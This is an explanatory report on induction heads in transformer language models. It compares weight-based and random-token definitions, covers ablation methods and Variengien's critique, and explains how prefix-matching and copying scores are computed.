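# Judging a Functional Description of an Attention Head: Induction Heads and the Limits of Behavioural Definitions

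## Attention heads and the two definitions of an induction head

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Heads move information from one position in a text to another. A large model has more than a thousand of them, and training, rather than a programmer, determines what each one does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer such networks, therefore study heads one by one and summarize each in a functional description, a short statement of what the head does.

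The best-known case is the induction head, usually described as finding an earlier copy of the current word and making the model more likely to predict the word that followed it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for heads in very small models and explained them by a circuit of two heads. Less than three months later, an overlapping group at the same company, Anthropic, redefined the term in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), using only the head's behaviour on sequences of random tokens. Both definitions are still in use, but neither establishes what such a head does across ordinary text, which is usually what people who read the name want to know.

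### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models of Elhage and colleagues). Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an example that Olsson and colleagues use. It comes to nine tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
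| Token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The | cat |

Tokenizers typically attach a space to the word that follows, so the "The" at position 1 and the "The" at position 8 are different tokens. The discussion below depends only on "cat", which is the same token both times.

At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a number called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "sat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30. Training reduces the average loss.

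The model has a vector at each position, called the residual stream. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained, this vector is a list of 768 numbers. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token, and every layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into logits.

Each layer is either an attention layer, which contains the heads, or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. So if the vector at position 9 holds any information about the "sat" at position 3, a head must have moved it there.

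### Inside one head

A head has to settle where to attend and what to write, and separate sets of weights govern the two. The QK circuit, for query and key, governs attention. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ at the current position and a key $W_K x_j$ at every position $j$ up to and including the current one. The dot product of query and key is an attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Leaving out scaling constants and normalisation:

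$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right)$$

The OV circuit, for output and value, governs what the head then adds to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$\mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

When a head at position 9 puts nearly all its attention weight on the word "sat" at position 3, it writes the result of applying the matrix $W_O W_V$ to the vector for "sat". The head copies if this result raises the logit of "sat", but it may have a different effect. Elhage and colleagues mention heads in somewhat larger models that pass on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Two heads can therefore have the same attention pattern but different functions, so a description based on attention alone is incomplete.

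Because the attention weights sum to one, a head always attends to something, even when there is nothing for it to do. In that case, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues describe attend to a special token at the start of the text. This token's value vector is small, so the head writes almost nothing.

### Ablation

Researchers test whether a head matters by replacing its output with something else (ablation) and comparing the model's logits or loss with those of the intact model. The choice of replacement affects the result.

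Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. If the head at position 9 was raising the logit of "sat", that logit falls. Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that the model never received this zero vector during training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar value and have little to do with the head's function. Mean ablation instead inserts the head's average output over a dataset, which, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), lowers the risk of activations that never occur in normal operation.

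*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) defines the difference between zero and mean ablation exactly by splitting the head's output into its average, $\mu$, and a part, $\delta(x)$, that depends on the text. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. A head that wrote the same vector everywhere could therefore look important under zero ablation but would appear to have no effect under mean ablation.

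Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the five heads most important for school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Performance fell by 40.6 on a percentage scale with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference within the variation between samples. But in a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!* on a different model, mean ablation often barely separated one group of heads from another.

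Resampling ablation runs the model on another text and inserts the output that the head produced there. The head really does produce this vector, though it may not suit its new context. The choice of the other text matters a lot, because the ablation preserves whatever the two texts have in common. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) show this in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, using GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with various numbers. The intact model assigned a probability of 88.1% to another number coming next. When they corrupted the input to head 5.6 (layer 5, head 6, counting from zero) with random noise, the probability fell to 82.5%. When they instead gave the head a prompt with a different number, the probability was 88.0%. They guess that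 the head helps to register that a number comes before the hyphen, which was also true in every replacement prompt.

Two procedural details come up again with induction heads. The first is where in the computation to zero a head's output. The heads in a GPT-2 layer share an output projection that mixes their contributions, so zeroing a slice of the layer's output after the projection removes a little of every head's contribution. Huang found this mistake in an existing implementation. On a copying task, its measured effects for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists of most important heads did not overlap.

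The other is whether later heads' attention patterns may change in response. Olsson and colleagues distinguish a full ablation, in which everything downstream can change, from a pattern-preserving one. For the latter, they run the model once and record all attention patterns, then run it again with the head's output set to zero and the recorded patterns forced into place. This preserves the head's effect on where later heads attend and removes only its effect on what they write and its direct effect on the logits.

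### The two-head circuit

Induction is the completion of a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text. It is usually written [A][B] ... [A] → [B], meaning that token B followed token A earlier, A has now appeared again, and so B is likely to come next. In the example, A is "cat" and B is "sat". The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning, which infers what will happen next from what happened before. The rule holds whatever A and B are. A model might expect "sat" after "cat" merely because "sat" often followed "cat" in its training text, but if the passage had begun "The cat seventeen", induction would favour "seventeen" when "cat" appeared again.

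A single head in a standard transformer cannot do this. From position 9 it would have to recognise position 3 as the place just after an earlier "cat", but the vector at position 3 initially contains no information about "cat". Elhage and colleagues found that models with one attention layer use a cruder method, in which heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and copy them. In models with two layers they found a better method, which works on the example as follows.

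1. At position 3, a head in the first layer attends to the position before it and writes the identity of "cat" into the residual stream. This is the previous-token head. Position 3 now carries two facts, that its token is "sat" and that "cat" came just before.
2. At position 9, a head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, "cat". Its keys read the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head writes. The key at position 3 matches the query, and the head attends there.
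3. The OV circuit of this second head copies "sat", which raises the logit of "sat" as the next token.

The link between the heads is K-composition, meaning that the output of an earlier head enters the key of a later one. (In Q-composition it enters the query, and in V-composition the value.) In symbols, with $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$, the second head's score from position $i$ to position $j$ contains the term

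$$e_i^\top W\, e_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O^{\mathrm{prev}} W_V^{\mathrm{prev}}$$

where "prev" marks the weights of the previous-token head. The subscript $j-1$ does the work. The score compares the current token with the token before the one attended to, and $W$ makes it large when the two are the same.

This account supplies a definition, though Elhage and colleagues did not present it as a formal one. A mechanistic induction head is a head whose attention comes from this matching term and whose OV circuit copies. Both conditions can be checked in the weights of a small model, without reference to any particular text. Elhage and colleagues did this by examining eigenvalues, which should be mostly positive for a matrix that maps tokens to themselves. In all their induction heads, both the matching matrix and the OV matrix had mostly positive eigenvalues. They concede that positive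 eigenvalues show copying on average but do not prove it for every token. Experiments that intervene on the circuit are a stronger test, and come later.

The account has held up in deliberately simple trained models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with two single-head attention layers and no MLP layers, and identified the steps in its weight matrices. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second matches on the token that the first retrieved, and the last matrix outputs what the second retrieved. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines the same kind of link between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 in GPT-2 small.

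A pattern-preserving ablation can also mislead in this circuit. The previous-token head contributes to induction by changing where the second head attends, and the ablation preserves that change. The previous-token head would therefore look unnecessary for induction, even though the second head could not work without it.

Muşat and colleagues call the pair of heads an induction head, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes induction heads as a circuit of at least two heads. Elhage and colleagues use the name only for the second head, which matches and copies. This report uses the term in their sense.

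### Other routes to the same behaviour

An induction head can also reach "sat" by a different mechanism, which Olsson and colleagues call "pointer arithmetic" and report evidence of in GPT-2. It relies on position embeddings, the vectors for "position 1", "position 2" and so on that GPT-2 adds to the residual stream at the start. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares the two mechanisms. In pointer arithmetic, the earlier head is a duplicate-token head. At position 9 it attends to the other "cat", at position 2, and copies that position's embedding into the residual stream at position 9. The induction head reads this embedding into its query, shifts it forward by one, and attends to the matching position, 3. It then copies "sat" as before.

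Pointer arithmetic composes through the query, so position 3 needs no record of "cat" and no previous-token head is involved. On the example, both mechanisms produce the same attention and the same prediction, but removing the previous-token head would break only the K-composition circuit. Anthropic's small models could not have used pointer arithmetic, because they add positional information only to queries and keys, not to the residual stream. GPT-2 can use either mechanism, and the pair of heads in *Talking Heads* suggests that it does not rely on pointer arithmetic alone.

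Heads can also differ in how much context they match. If the text had read "The cat sat. My cat ran. My cat", a head that matches one token would match both earlier occurrences of "cat" and have no basis for favouring "ran" over "sat", while a head that matches "My cat" would favour "ran". Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that make a fuzzy match over several preceding tokens, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that a three-token window explained the heads in a two-layer model better than a one-token window. In the model that Elhage and colleagues analysed first, a bug had distorted the diagram of which heads compose with which. The corrected diagram, which they added later, shows two of the induction heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

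Changing the architecture allows other ways to produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues built models in which each key is a learned blend of the key at its own position and the key at the position before. This gives a head the shifted key directly, so a single layer is enough, and one-layer models with this change showed the abrupt gain in the use of context that otherwise needs two layers. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a construction with three layers and no positional encoding. It proves that suitable weights exist, which is weaker than finding them in a trained model, but it also shows that someone who sees a model complete [A][B] ... [A] with [B] cannot infer from that how the model did it.

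### The behavioural definition

Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, left the mechanism out of their definition. They count a head as an induction head if it shows two properties on a repeated random sequence of tokens.

- *Prefix matching:* the head attends from the current token to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of it.
- *Copying:* the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

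This is a paraphrase, which is necessary for prefix matching because the published wording, taken literally, reverses the order. It describes the head as attending to tokens that "were followed by" the current one, but the next sentence makes clear that the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next. Olsson and colleagues also restate the definition more broadly, to cover any head that makes [B] more likely after [A][B] ... [A] in such a sequence.

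Using random tokens rules out attention based on which words usually follow each other. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head might attend from the second "cat" to "sat" simply because "sat" is the sort of word that follows "cat", as heads in one-layer models do. In a random sequence, no token is a natural successor of any other, so a head that still attends to the right place must be using the repetition. Heads' scores for both properties fall along a continuum, although Olsson and colleagues saw a clear subset of heads scoring far above chance.

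They gave two reasons for the change. First, their earlier usage had been "a bit vague". They had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and had called the heads in that cluster induction heads. Second, they wanted to make claims about models of up to 13 billion parameters, and weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP layers. In an attention-only model, one can follow a path from input token to attention score by multiplying matrices together. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function in the middle of the path, so multiplying matrices is no longer enough. At the time they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in any model with MLP layers, but anyone can run random tokens through a model of any size and look at the attention.

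"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads narrowly, by their copying of literal sequences. Its hypothesis is that these heads also do something much wider, and account for most of a model's ability to use its context. If the definition had included that wider function, the claim would have been true by definition. The paper therefore sets out to show separately that the heads have the wider function, and that in small models they also fit the mechanistic definition. The second claim could be checked directly in small attention-only models, where the behavioural scores correlated well with the corresponding measures on the weights. No such check was available for the large models.

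Under the mechanistic definition, finding the circuit in the weights establishes that a head can perform induction, but not how much of its output in ordinary text comes from that circuit or whether it has other functions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, for example, describe a head that copies both with and without a prefix match. The definition also excludes heads that reach the same result by pointer arithmetic, which is a drawback for anyone who cares more about what the model does than how it does it.

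The behavioural definition includes those heads but gives no information about mechanism. Li and colleagues note that the matching and copying scores likewise describe a head's behaviour without explaining how it works inside. The larger problem for a functional description is that the test uses repeated random tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call "totally off distribution", that is, unlike anything in the training text. A head that passes this test might do the same thing in a novel or a news report wherever a phrase recurs. It might instead do something more general, of which literal copying is a special case, or spend most of its attention on an unrelated task that doesn't arise with random tokens. Its scores on the random sequence could be identical in all of these cases.

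## Deciding what the description claims

A researcher who writes that head H is an induction head may mean any of at least six things. A different observation would refute each claim, so an experiment can settle one and leave the others open.

| Reading | What it says about H | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | On a stated kind of input, such as repeated random tokens, H attends to the token after the earlier copy and raises its logit. | On fresh inputs of that kind, H attends to that token, or raises its logit, no more than an arbitrary head does. |
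| Occurrence | H does the same in natural text. | Where tokens recur in a random sample of text, H attends elsewhere or does not raise the logit of the token that came next before. |
| Main function | Induction accounts for most of what H does in natural text. | Over a random sample of text, induction explains less than half of H's effect on the predictions. |
| Only function | H does nothing else. | In one reproducible kind of context, H changes the predictions in a way that induction does not explain. |
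| Mechanism | H finds the right position by a given route, such as the two-head circuit. | H attends to the right position just as strongly after an experimenter cuts that route. |
| Reliance | The model needs H for some ability, such as making use of its context. | The ability survives the removal of H, and no other component has stepped in to compensate. |

Some of these claims are harder to establish than others. A batch of random sequences is enough to show capability. One exception refutes a claim about H's only function, but no finite sample of text can prove it. A claim about H's main function concerns proportions, so testing it requires a unit of measurement and text that wasn't chosen for its repetitions. The unit matters because an induction head may put most of its attention on the first token of the text, because it has nothing to copy, and those positions count for little when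 the unit is effect on the predictions.

Few of the claims follow from one another. A head whose main function in natural text is induction must do induction in natural text, but it might still fail on random tokens. A model might rely on H for translation because H does something nobody has described. High scores on random tokens establish that a head can do induction on random tokens, but the other five claims need separate evidence.

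Even a claim about capability can be too vague to test. "Finds an earlier copy of the current token" does not specify which copy when the token has occurred several times with different successors. Saanum (2025) gave models sequences in which the right successor depended on the surrounding context. Most of the induction heads came to attend more to successors from the matching context. One spread its attention evenly over the contexts for the first three repetitions, then concentrated on the right one. A description of that head has to include the number of repetitions to be accurate about the early ones.

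### Variengien's argument

*Some common confusion about induction heads* (Variengien, 2023) makes the best-known complaint about the behavioural definition, calling it "a useful yet incomplete characterization of attention heads". Variengien wrote it after six months of interpretability work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The two definitions rest on different evidence, one on weights and the other on scores on random tokens. This difference matters most for models with MLP layers, where Olsson and colleagues could not check the scores against the weights.

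Variengien adds that the two-head circuit is an incomplete account even of a two-layer model. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports Redwood experiments that tested a simple version of the circuit, and Variengien takes them to show that the heads use many more paths than the circuit contains. Variengien leaves open whether the published account is "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on". The extra paths are evidence against the claim about mechanism, but they do not show that the heads do anything besides induction, because a path that lets a head match two preceding tokens instead of one is still part of induction.

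Another criticism is that writers slip from one definition to the other. They typically introduce induction heads as the two-head circuit, then say that these heads matter because they may account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text. But the circuit came from toy models, while the claim about in-context learning concerns heads that researchers selected by their scores. Together, the two statements suggest that the mechanism behind in-context learning in large models is known, which neither paper had shown.

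Variengien gives little evidence that this happens often, only links to two texts and conversations with people who were confused. A companion piece, Chan's *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI* (2023), also relies on conversations. Still, an example is easy to find. Olsson and colleagues call the induction head "a circuit" in their introduction, before they define it as a single head. Their thesis is also partly about mechanism, since it attributes most in-context learning to circuits with the same mechanism as those in small models, or a similar one. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the slide happens when someone repeats it as a finding. The complaint is mainly about their readers, since Variengien concedes in a footnote that neither paper claims to explain a head deep inside a large model from its behaviour on random tokens, and Chan notes that Olsson and colleagues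 were clear about which kind of definition they were giving.

The last step in the argument is the claim that a head's behaviour on random tokens is little evidence of its general behaviour. Variengien compares heads with neurons, which may respond to several unrelated features. Testing a neuron on a narrow set of inputs will miss any feature those inputs lack. Two examples support the comparison. Some high-scoring heads in Anthropic's largest model also help with translation, and four high-scoring heads in GPT-2 small play two different roles when the model identifies who received something in a sentence.

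These examples show that a high score does not establish that induction is a head's only function. They don't show how often high-scoring heads do something else, or how much of their behaviour that accounts for. If a survey found that nearly all such heads mostly do induction in natural text, the score would be a good guide to their general behaviour. Variengien's conclusion that these heads "generally aren't just doing induction" may well be true, but a handful of cases is too few to support "generally".

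### The fallback conjecture

Variengien also suggests, though only as a conjecture, a reason the test might be misleading. Some heads may process context in complicated ways that depend on the richness of ordinary text. Random tokens remove every meaningful relation except the repetition, so induction would be the only useful thing left for such a head to do.

An invented head shows how it could happen. Suppose H looks back over 50 positions. Its weights add 5 to the attention score of the token after the earlier copy, and on random tokens every other position scores 0. The softmax then gives the right token a share of

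$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 49} \approx 0.75$$

Now suppose that H also responds to some feature of ordinary prose, and that in a natural passage this feature adds 8 to the score of a different position. The right token's share becomes

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^8 + 48} \approx 0.05$$

H passes the test on random tokens but does almost no induction in the passage, even though the part of H that matches repeated tokens is the same in both cases. A competing term that random tokens never trigger is therefore enough to produce the behaviour the conjecture describes, without a special switch inside the head. This example does not show that real heads work this way.

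Olsson and colleagues had already noticed that the same heads copy random text and do more abstract things, and they offered two other explanations. The head may run a general algorithm of which copying is a special case, just as translating English into English would be copying. Or it may copy literally when it works alone and match more abstractly when it uses the output of earlier layers. Under either explanation, a wider description, such as "finds a similar earlier context and predicts what followed it", would cover what the head does on random tokens and in ordinary text. If Variengien's conjecture is right, even a wider description like this may not work, because what the head usually does may have nothing to do with matching.

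An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping a repeated phrase fixed and varying how much other useful context surrounds it. If the conjecture is right, the head will attend less to the earlier successor as the other context becomes more informative. One observation already counts against the conjecture, though only for a single head. Olsson and colleagues show a high-scoring head in their 13-billion-parameter model completing repeated names and phrases in the opening of a novel, where plenty of other context is available. But they picked that head as their simplest case, so it doesn't show how common such heads are.

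In a comment on the post, Arora asked about the opposite error, whether the test might miss heads that do something like induction in ordinary text but stay inactive on random tokens because these are so unlike the training data. Variengien had no confident answer but described a related experiment. For each head in GPT-2 small, the experimenters replaced the distant part of the head's input with text from an unrelated passage and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended heavily on distant context but scored low on the induction test. The comment gives no numbers, and Variengien did not know whether those heads were doing induction or something else. The experiment shows that the scores miss some heads that use distant context, but it does not test the fallback conjecture, which is about heads that score high.

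### When incompleteness is a fault

The definition seems to work better for sorting heads than for summarising what they do. Olsson and colleagues needed to compare heads across 34 models with between one and 40 layers, and at up to 200 points during the training of each small model. They applied one test to all of them and found that high-scoring heads appear abruptly early in training, during the same period in which models become much better at using their context. A definition in terms of weights would have excluded most of those models, and a test on ordinary text would have included heads that only encode which words tend to follow each other.

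Chan argues more generally that behavioural definitions are easier to check and work even when nobody understands the thing being defined. People could identify fire by its heat and colour even when the accepted theory wrongly said that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Defining fire in terms of phlogiston would have made that mistake part of the word's meaning. Defining induction heads in large models by the two-head circuit would run a similar risk.

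Olsson and colleagues also did not rely on the scores alone. For each type of model, they graded their evidence for the wider claim that induction heads supply most in-context learning. They call the evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, where they removed heads one at a time; medium and causal for small models with MLP layers; and medium and correlational for the largest models, where they removed no heads. They describe their examples of more abstract behaviour, including translation, as support only for the plausibility of the wider claim.

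Both sides accept the translation heads and reject the idea that these heads only copy. Variengien thinks they show that the definition leaves something out. Olsson and colleagues need them for their own thesis, because a head that could only copy literal sequences could hardly account for most in-context learning. Variengien credits Anthropic with foreseeing the problem, and guesses that this is why the definition uses a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no label.

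Every short description of a head leaves something out. The omission is a fault when somebody draws a conclusion that depends on the missing part. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a model from repeating long passages word for word, and plans to remove the heads that score highest for induction on random tokens. Those scores are a reasonable basis for choosing which heads to try. The engineer may also expect the model to be otherwise unaffected, but that would require induction to be the heads' only function, or nearly so. If some of them also help with translation, the expectation is wrong, even though the scores were accurate. Chan likewise argues that the effects of removing a head are easier to predict if one knows its mechanism, because a head chosen by its behaviour may also be running several other heuristics.

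How a description is incomplete also matters. A head that matches similar words as well as identical ones may have a single function that the usual description states too narrowly, in which case it needs a wider description. A head that does induction in one context and something unrelated in another needs two descriptions. Chan cites a possible case in a four-layer attention-only model, where head 1.4 acts both as an induction head and as a loose kind of previous-token head. Finding that a head does more than literal copying does not show whether it needs a wider description or a second one.

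A single head may also be the wrong thing to describe. A function may be spread over several heads, each of which also carries parts of other functions. This is called attention superposition. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report in *Progress on Attention* that Anthropic's interpretability team made it a research priority, partly because a toy model had shown it could occur. If it is common in large models, claims that a head has only one function will usually be false, and "this head does induction" may describe one head's part in a function that several heads perform together.

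### How papers word their claims

Much of this confusion would disappear if authors stated which claim they were making. Two position papers from 2026 tried to measure how well the wording of interpretability papers matches the evidence. Neither focuses on induction heads, and both have weaknesses that make their numbers less reliable.

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten papers, including some of the field's most prominent, stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, a researcher who removes a head and finds the model worse at a task must assume that the removal did no unrelated damage before concluding that the head normally performs the task. A single coder read the papers. None had a section setting out such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five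 treated a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation effect, as enough to establish the causal claim, and three more did so with caveats. Lin and Liu chose the papers to illustrate their position and do not offer the results as an estimate for the field.

They then had two people code 30 papers independently. The coders also found no paper with a dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the full paper has one. The earlier result of zero out of ten is better evidence, despite the small sample, because it came from a search of the main text. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a measure of success for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders disagreed often. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.43 on this question and 0.26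 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ran a larger pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They used computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of claim. Associations (A goes together with B) are on the lowest rung, followed by interventions (changing A changes B) and then counterfactuals (for this particular input, B would have been different if A had been). They assigned each claim one rung for its method and one for its wording, and recorded a gap when the wording was on the higher rung.

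Joshi and colleagues found a gap in 53.5% of the claims they could score, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The figure fell to 47.0% when they excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrasing, such as "the circuit" for a circuit that may have rivals. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%. They warn against taking these rates as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable. A paper with a bold abstract and a careful discussion section still counts as having a gap.

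A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original coding under human oversight. Seven models then repeated it with a fixed prompt, and their gap rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Opus 4.5 was one of the seven, and its rate fell to 41.9%. Agreement about the strength of the wording was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The scheme is also inconsistent about the verb "encodes", which the coding instructions put on the highest rung and the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other authors puts on the lowest. Some of the gaps would disappear under the checklist's reading. "About half" is therefore a loose estimate that depends heavily on how a few verbs are interpreted.

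The coding instructions place "this head does X" on the highest rung and the inspection of attention patterns on the lowest. A paper that looked at attention on random tokens and then wrote "this head performs induction" would therefore get the largest possible gap between claim and evidence. That is fair if readers take the sentence as a claim about the head's function in general, but unfair if the paper has defined an induction head as one with high scores, because "H is an induction head" then means only that H scored high.

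The ladder also misses one way that a description of a head can go beyond its evidence. Moving from "H does this on random tokens" to "H does this in natural text" changes the inputs but not the rung, so the gap score would not register it. Joshi and colleagues do mention that authors extend findings from one kind of input too far to others, and their checklist has a line for this, "This applies to: (and not beyond)". For a head known only by its scores, an accurate entry would name only the model and repeated random tokens.

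## Scoring a head on repeated random tokens

Papers that test heads on repeated random tokens differ in how many tokens they draw, how often they repeat them, how high a head has to score, and whether they check that the head copies. The same head can therefore count as an induction head in one paper and not in another.

### The prefix-matching score

The original procedure, from Olsson and colleagues, has five steps.

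1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the least common ones.
2. Write this sequence four times in a row and put a start-of-sequence token in front.
3. Run the model on the result and record the head's attention weights.
4. From each token in the second, third and fourth copies, take the head's attention to the positions that induction picks out in the earlier text, and average these weights.
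5. Do the same for ten sequences and average the results.

Most later papers write the sequence only twice, which makes the score easier to define. Put the start token at position 0 and the N random tokens at positions 1 to N, then again at N+1 to 2N. The token at position t in the second copy also stands at t−N in the first, and the token that followed it there is at t−N+1. With a(t, j) for the attention weight from position t to position j, the score is

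$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{a(N+1,\, 2) + a(N+2,\, 3) + \dots + a(2N-1,\, N)}{N-1}$$

Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, use this formula with N = 50 and average over 40 sequences. The sum leaves out the last token, whose earlier occurrence was followed by the first token of the second copy. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, include that token and divide by N. At N = 50, this difference can change the score by at most 0.02.

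For example, if N = 4 and the tokens are "lamp", "seven", "river" and "blue", the input is the start token followed by "lamp seven river blue lamp seven river blue".

| Position t | Token | Position to score | Attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | 2 (seven) | 0.8 |
| 6 | seven | 3 (river) | 0.7 |
| 7 | river | 4 (blue) | 0.6 |

The head's score is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.7. A head that spread its attention evenly over the six, seven and eight available positions would give the targets 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8, and would score 0.14.

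Scores from the four-copy and two-copy versions are on different scales. A token in the fourth copy has three earlier successors, and the head's attention to them cannot add up to more than 1. If every weight counts equally in the average, as Olsson and colleagues' description implies, a perfect head scores 0.5 with four copies and 1 with two.

Their text is also inconsistent about which position to score. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the second "cat" could attend to the word before its earlier copy ("The"), to the earlier copy itself ("cat") or to the word after that copy ("sat"). The definition means "sat", despite the reversed wording mentioned earlier. The instructions for computing the score refer to tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which is "The". A third passage describes the head as attending to "previous instances of the present token", which is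 "cat".

The paper's change log partly explains this. In September 2022 the researchers changed the phrase "tokens that were preceded by the current token", calling it a mistake. But "sat" is preceded by "cat", so the old phrase was right, and the change seems to have introduced the error. Their code probably still scored the right position. In small models its results correlated well with a measure of the weights that is large when the current token matches the token before the attended one, and only "sat" fits that description. The formulas in the recent papers discussed here all score this position too.

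### The copying score

Olsson and colleagues measure copying on a separate input, 25 random tokens with no repetition. They take what the head writes into the residual stream and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which gives the head's direct contribution to every logit. They subtract the mean, because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, and set all negative values to zero, so that only increases count. Then they divide the increase for the attended token by the increase for all tokens in the sample. They give the range of this ratio, r, as 0 to 0.5, and stretch it to run from −1 to 1:

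$$\mathrm{copying} = 4r - 1$$

A ratio of 0.4 gives a copying score of 0.6. The midpoint of the scale does not correspond to chance, because a head that raised all 25 tokens equally would have a ratio of at most 1/25, and so a copying score of at most −0.84. A score of −1 is ambiguous, because a head that raises other tokens' logits gets it whether it lowers the attended token's logit or leaves it unchanged. Anyone reproducing the score also has to guess the denominator, because the attended token's share of the total increase could reach 1, and the paper does not explain why the ratio stops at 0.5.

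Olsson and colleagues report that they left out the start token by mistake in this procedure. The start token gives a head somewhere to attend when it has nothing to match, so some heads that did prefix matching on real text got unusually low scores on the test sequences. Even without this mistake, the test measures copying where an induction head has no match to act on. Aoyama and colleagues avoid this problem with a version that compares the head's contribution to the correct next token's logit with its contribution to the logits of the other tokens in the sample.

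### Length and choice of tokens

The score of a head with even attention depends on sequence length. For two copies without a start token, the score is as follows.

| Tokens in one copy | 8 | 20 | 50 | 128 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with even attention | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.0007 |

A score of 0.1 is therefore close to the even-attention level with eight tokens, but seven times that level with 50. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) use sequences of 8 to 20 tokens and treat a score of about 0.1 as the noise level early in training.

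Length also changes the score of a head that does match. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a head adds 5 to the attention score of the right token and 0 everywhere else. The softmax divides attention among all visible positions, so every extra position takes a little away from the right one. This head would score 0.93 with eight tokens, 0.67 with 50 and 0.09 with 1,000. With a cut-off at 0.3, it would count as an induction head in the first two tests but not in the third.

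Scores on very long sequences should therefore be low for most heads. Yet *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores between 0.26 and 0.54 on 1,000 common tokens repeated once, for eight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also reports that most heads within a model score about the same. If the averages are right, a large share of all heads in some of these models would pass a cut-off of 0.3. That is hard to reconcile with the other papers, which find a minority of high-scoring heads, and the published scores may not come from the printed formula. The ranking still seems informative, since ablating the top-ranked heads generally weakened the tendency to continue a repeated sequence in models that had it.

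The pool of tokens also varies. Fedorchenko and Alumäe draw from the whole vocabulary, while Bajaj and colleagues use common tokens. Common tokens can bring back some of the natural associations that random tokens are meant to remove, because a shuffled list will sometimes put "blue" before "sky".

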